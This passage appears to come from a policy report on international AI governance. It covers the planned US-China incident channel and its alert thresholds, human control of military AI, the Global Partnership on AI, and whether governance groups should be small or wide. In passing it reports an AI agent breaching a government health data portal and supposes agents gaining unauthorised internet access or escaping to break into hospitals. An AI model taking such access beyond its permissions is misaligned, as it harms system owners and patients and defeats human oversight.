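The channel is the most practical part of the agreement and could be useful even if the dialogue achieves nothing else. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government first has to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then need a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably some technical staff.

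Experts already differ on the threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the same had happened in China without harming any patients, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, while Chan's might not have. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts and be easier for each government to accept. But a warning sent after a hospital has shut down would come too late to prevent the harm, though it could still stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack.

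EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account.

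Bessent went further on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would be broader than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation. Until the governments answer this, an army could let AI choose hundreds of targets after one human approval and claim to have kept to the agreement.

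Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to hold back. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

### The Global Partnership on AI

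Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. Its experts worked on responsible AI, data, the future of work, and innovation. By 2023 it had 29 members, including India and Brazil, which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. China was not a member. India hosted the partnership's annual meeting that December. The partnership gave some large developing countries equal standing with G7 members, but its projects had little to do with frontier models. In July 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's, and its non-OECD members kept their seats.

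### The declaration on military AI

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They promise to test military AI systems throughout their use, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not binding, and China has not joined. The first version also included human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the revised text that November. Biden and Xi agreed on much the same principle in bilateral talks a year later. Military AI still has no settled forum, because the UN's panel and dialogue exclude it. In November 2026, China and the Netherlands jointly supported multilateral governance of military AI and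 a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

### A small group or everyone?

Those who preferred a small group in 2023 could point to the danger of leaks. If each government that receives a sensitive test result has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one leak is just under 10% with ten governments (1 − 0.99^10) and about 86% with all 193 members of the UN. The 1% is invented, and some governments are much more careful than others, but the risk grows quickly with membership.

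A small group can also expand later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches how an international agency could grow out of the Network of institutes and the summits. Members would start with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries would have a reason to join because only those that followed the rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for controlled nuclear goods.

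Supporters of wider membership replied that rules made by a few countries would not apply widely enough. Some of China's frontier developers publish their models' weights. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Kimi K3 and other Chinese open models were at the centre of a bitter dispute in the American AI industry. The Bletchley testing plan does not apply to these models, although people in all ten of its countries can download them. Limited membership also raises a question of fairness. If an escaped agent can break into a hospital in Lagos as easily as one in London, it is hard to justify giving the British government a say in the precautions but not the Nigerian government.

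The cases support keeping the group small when results are sensitive, but less than advocates of a small group would have hoped. Britain and the United States jointly tested unreleased models, which would be unthinkable at the UN. But in June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two American models, even those from its close partners. The Network's exercises relied heavily on public models and benchmarks, so excluding China from the exercises protected few secrets, if any.

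Belfield's incentive has also become weaker. A threat to withhold chips works best on countries that cannot make their own. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own, although he thinks they are many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The threat is real for developing countries, but governments that join under pressure are unlikely to consider the rules legitimate. China's initiative was aimed at this kind of arrangement.

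The UN panel and dialogue gave the 118 absent countries a place in the discussion, but advocates of wide membership cannot yet name a safeguard that any developer adopted because of it. The forums also lack full reach, because the United States, which has the most frontier developers, rejects the idea of wide membership.

The number of members also does not fully explain how detailed a text can be. The Council of Europe negotiated without China, and its members still could not agree on one rule for companies. The US–China dialogue has only two members and has not published a threshold for incidents. In both cases, the governments disagreed about what they were willing to give up, and having fewer members would not have changed that.

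It makes more sense to choose the membership for each task. Details of dangerous capabilities belong in a small group. A warning that an AI agent is loose on the internet can be shared more widely, because it reveals little and every connected country can use it. A system for such warnings could include China and most of the developing world without revealing anyone's test questions. At present, few countries could contribute much to it. Of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, at most seven (fewer than 30%) have relatively stable domestic arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.
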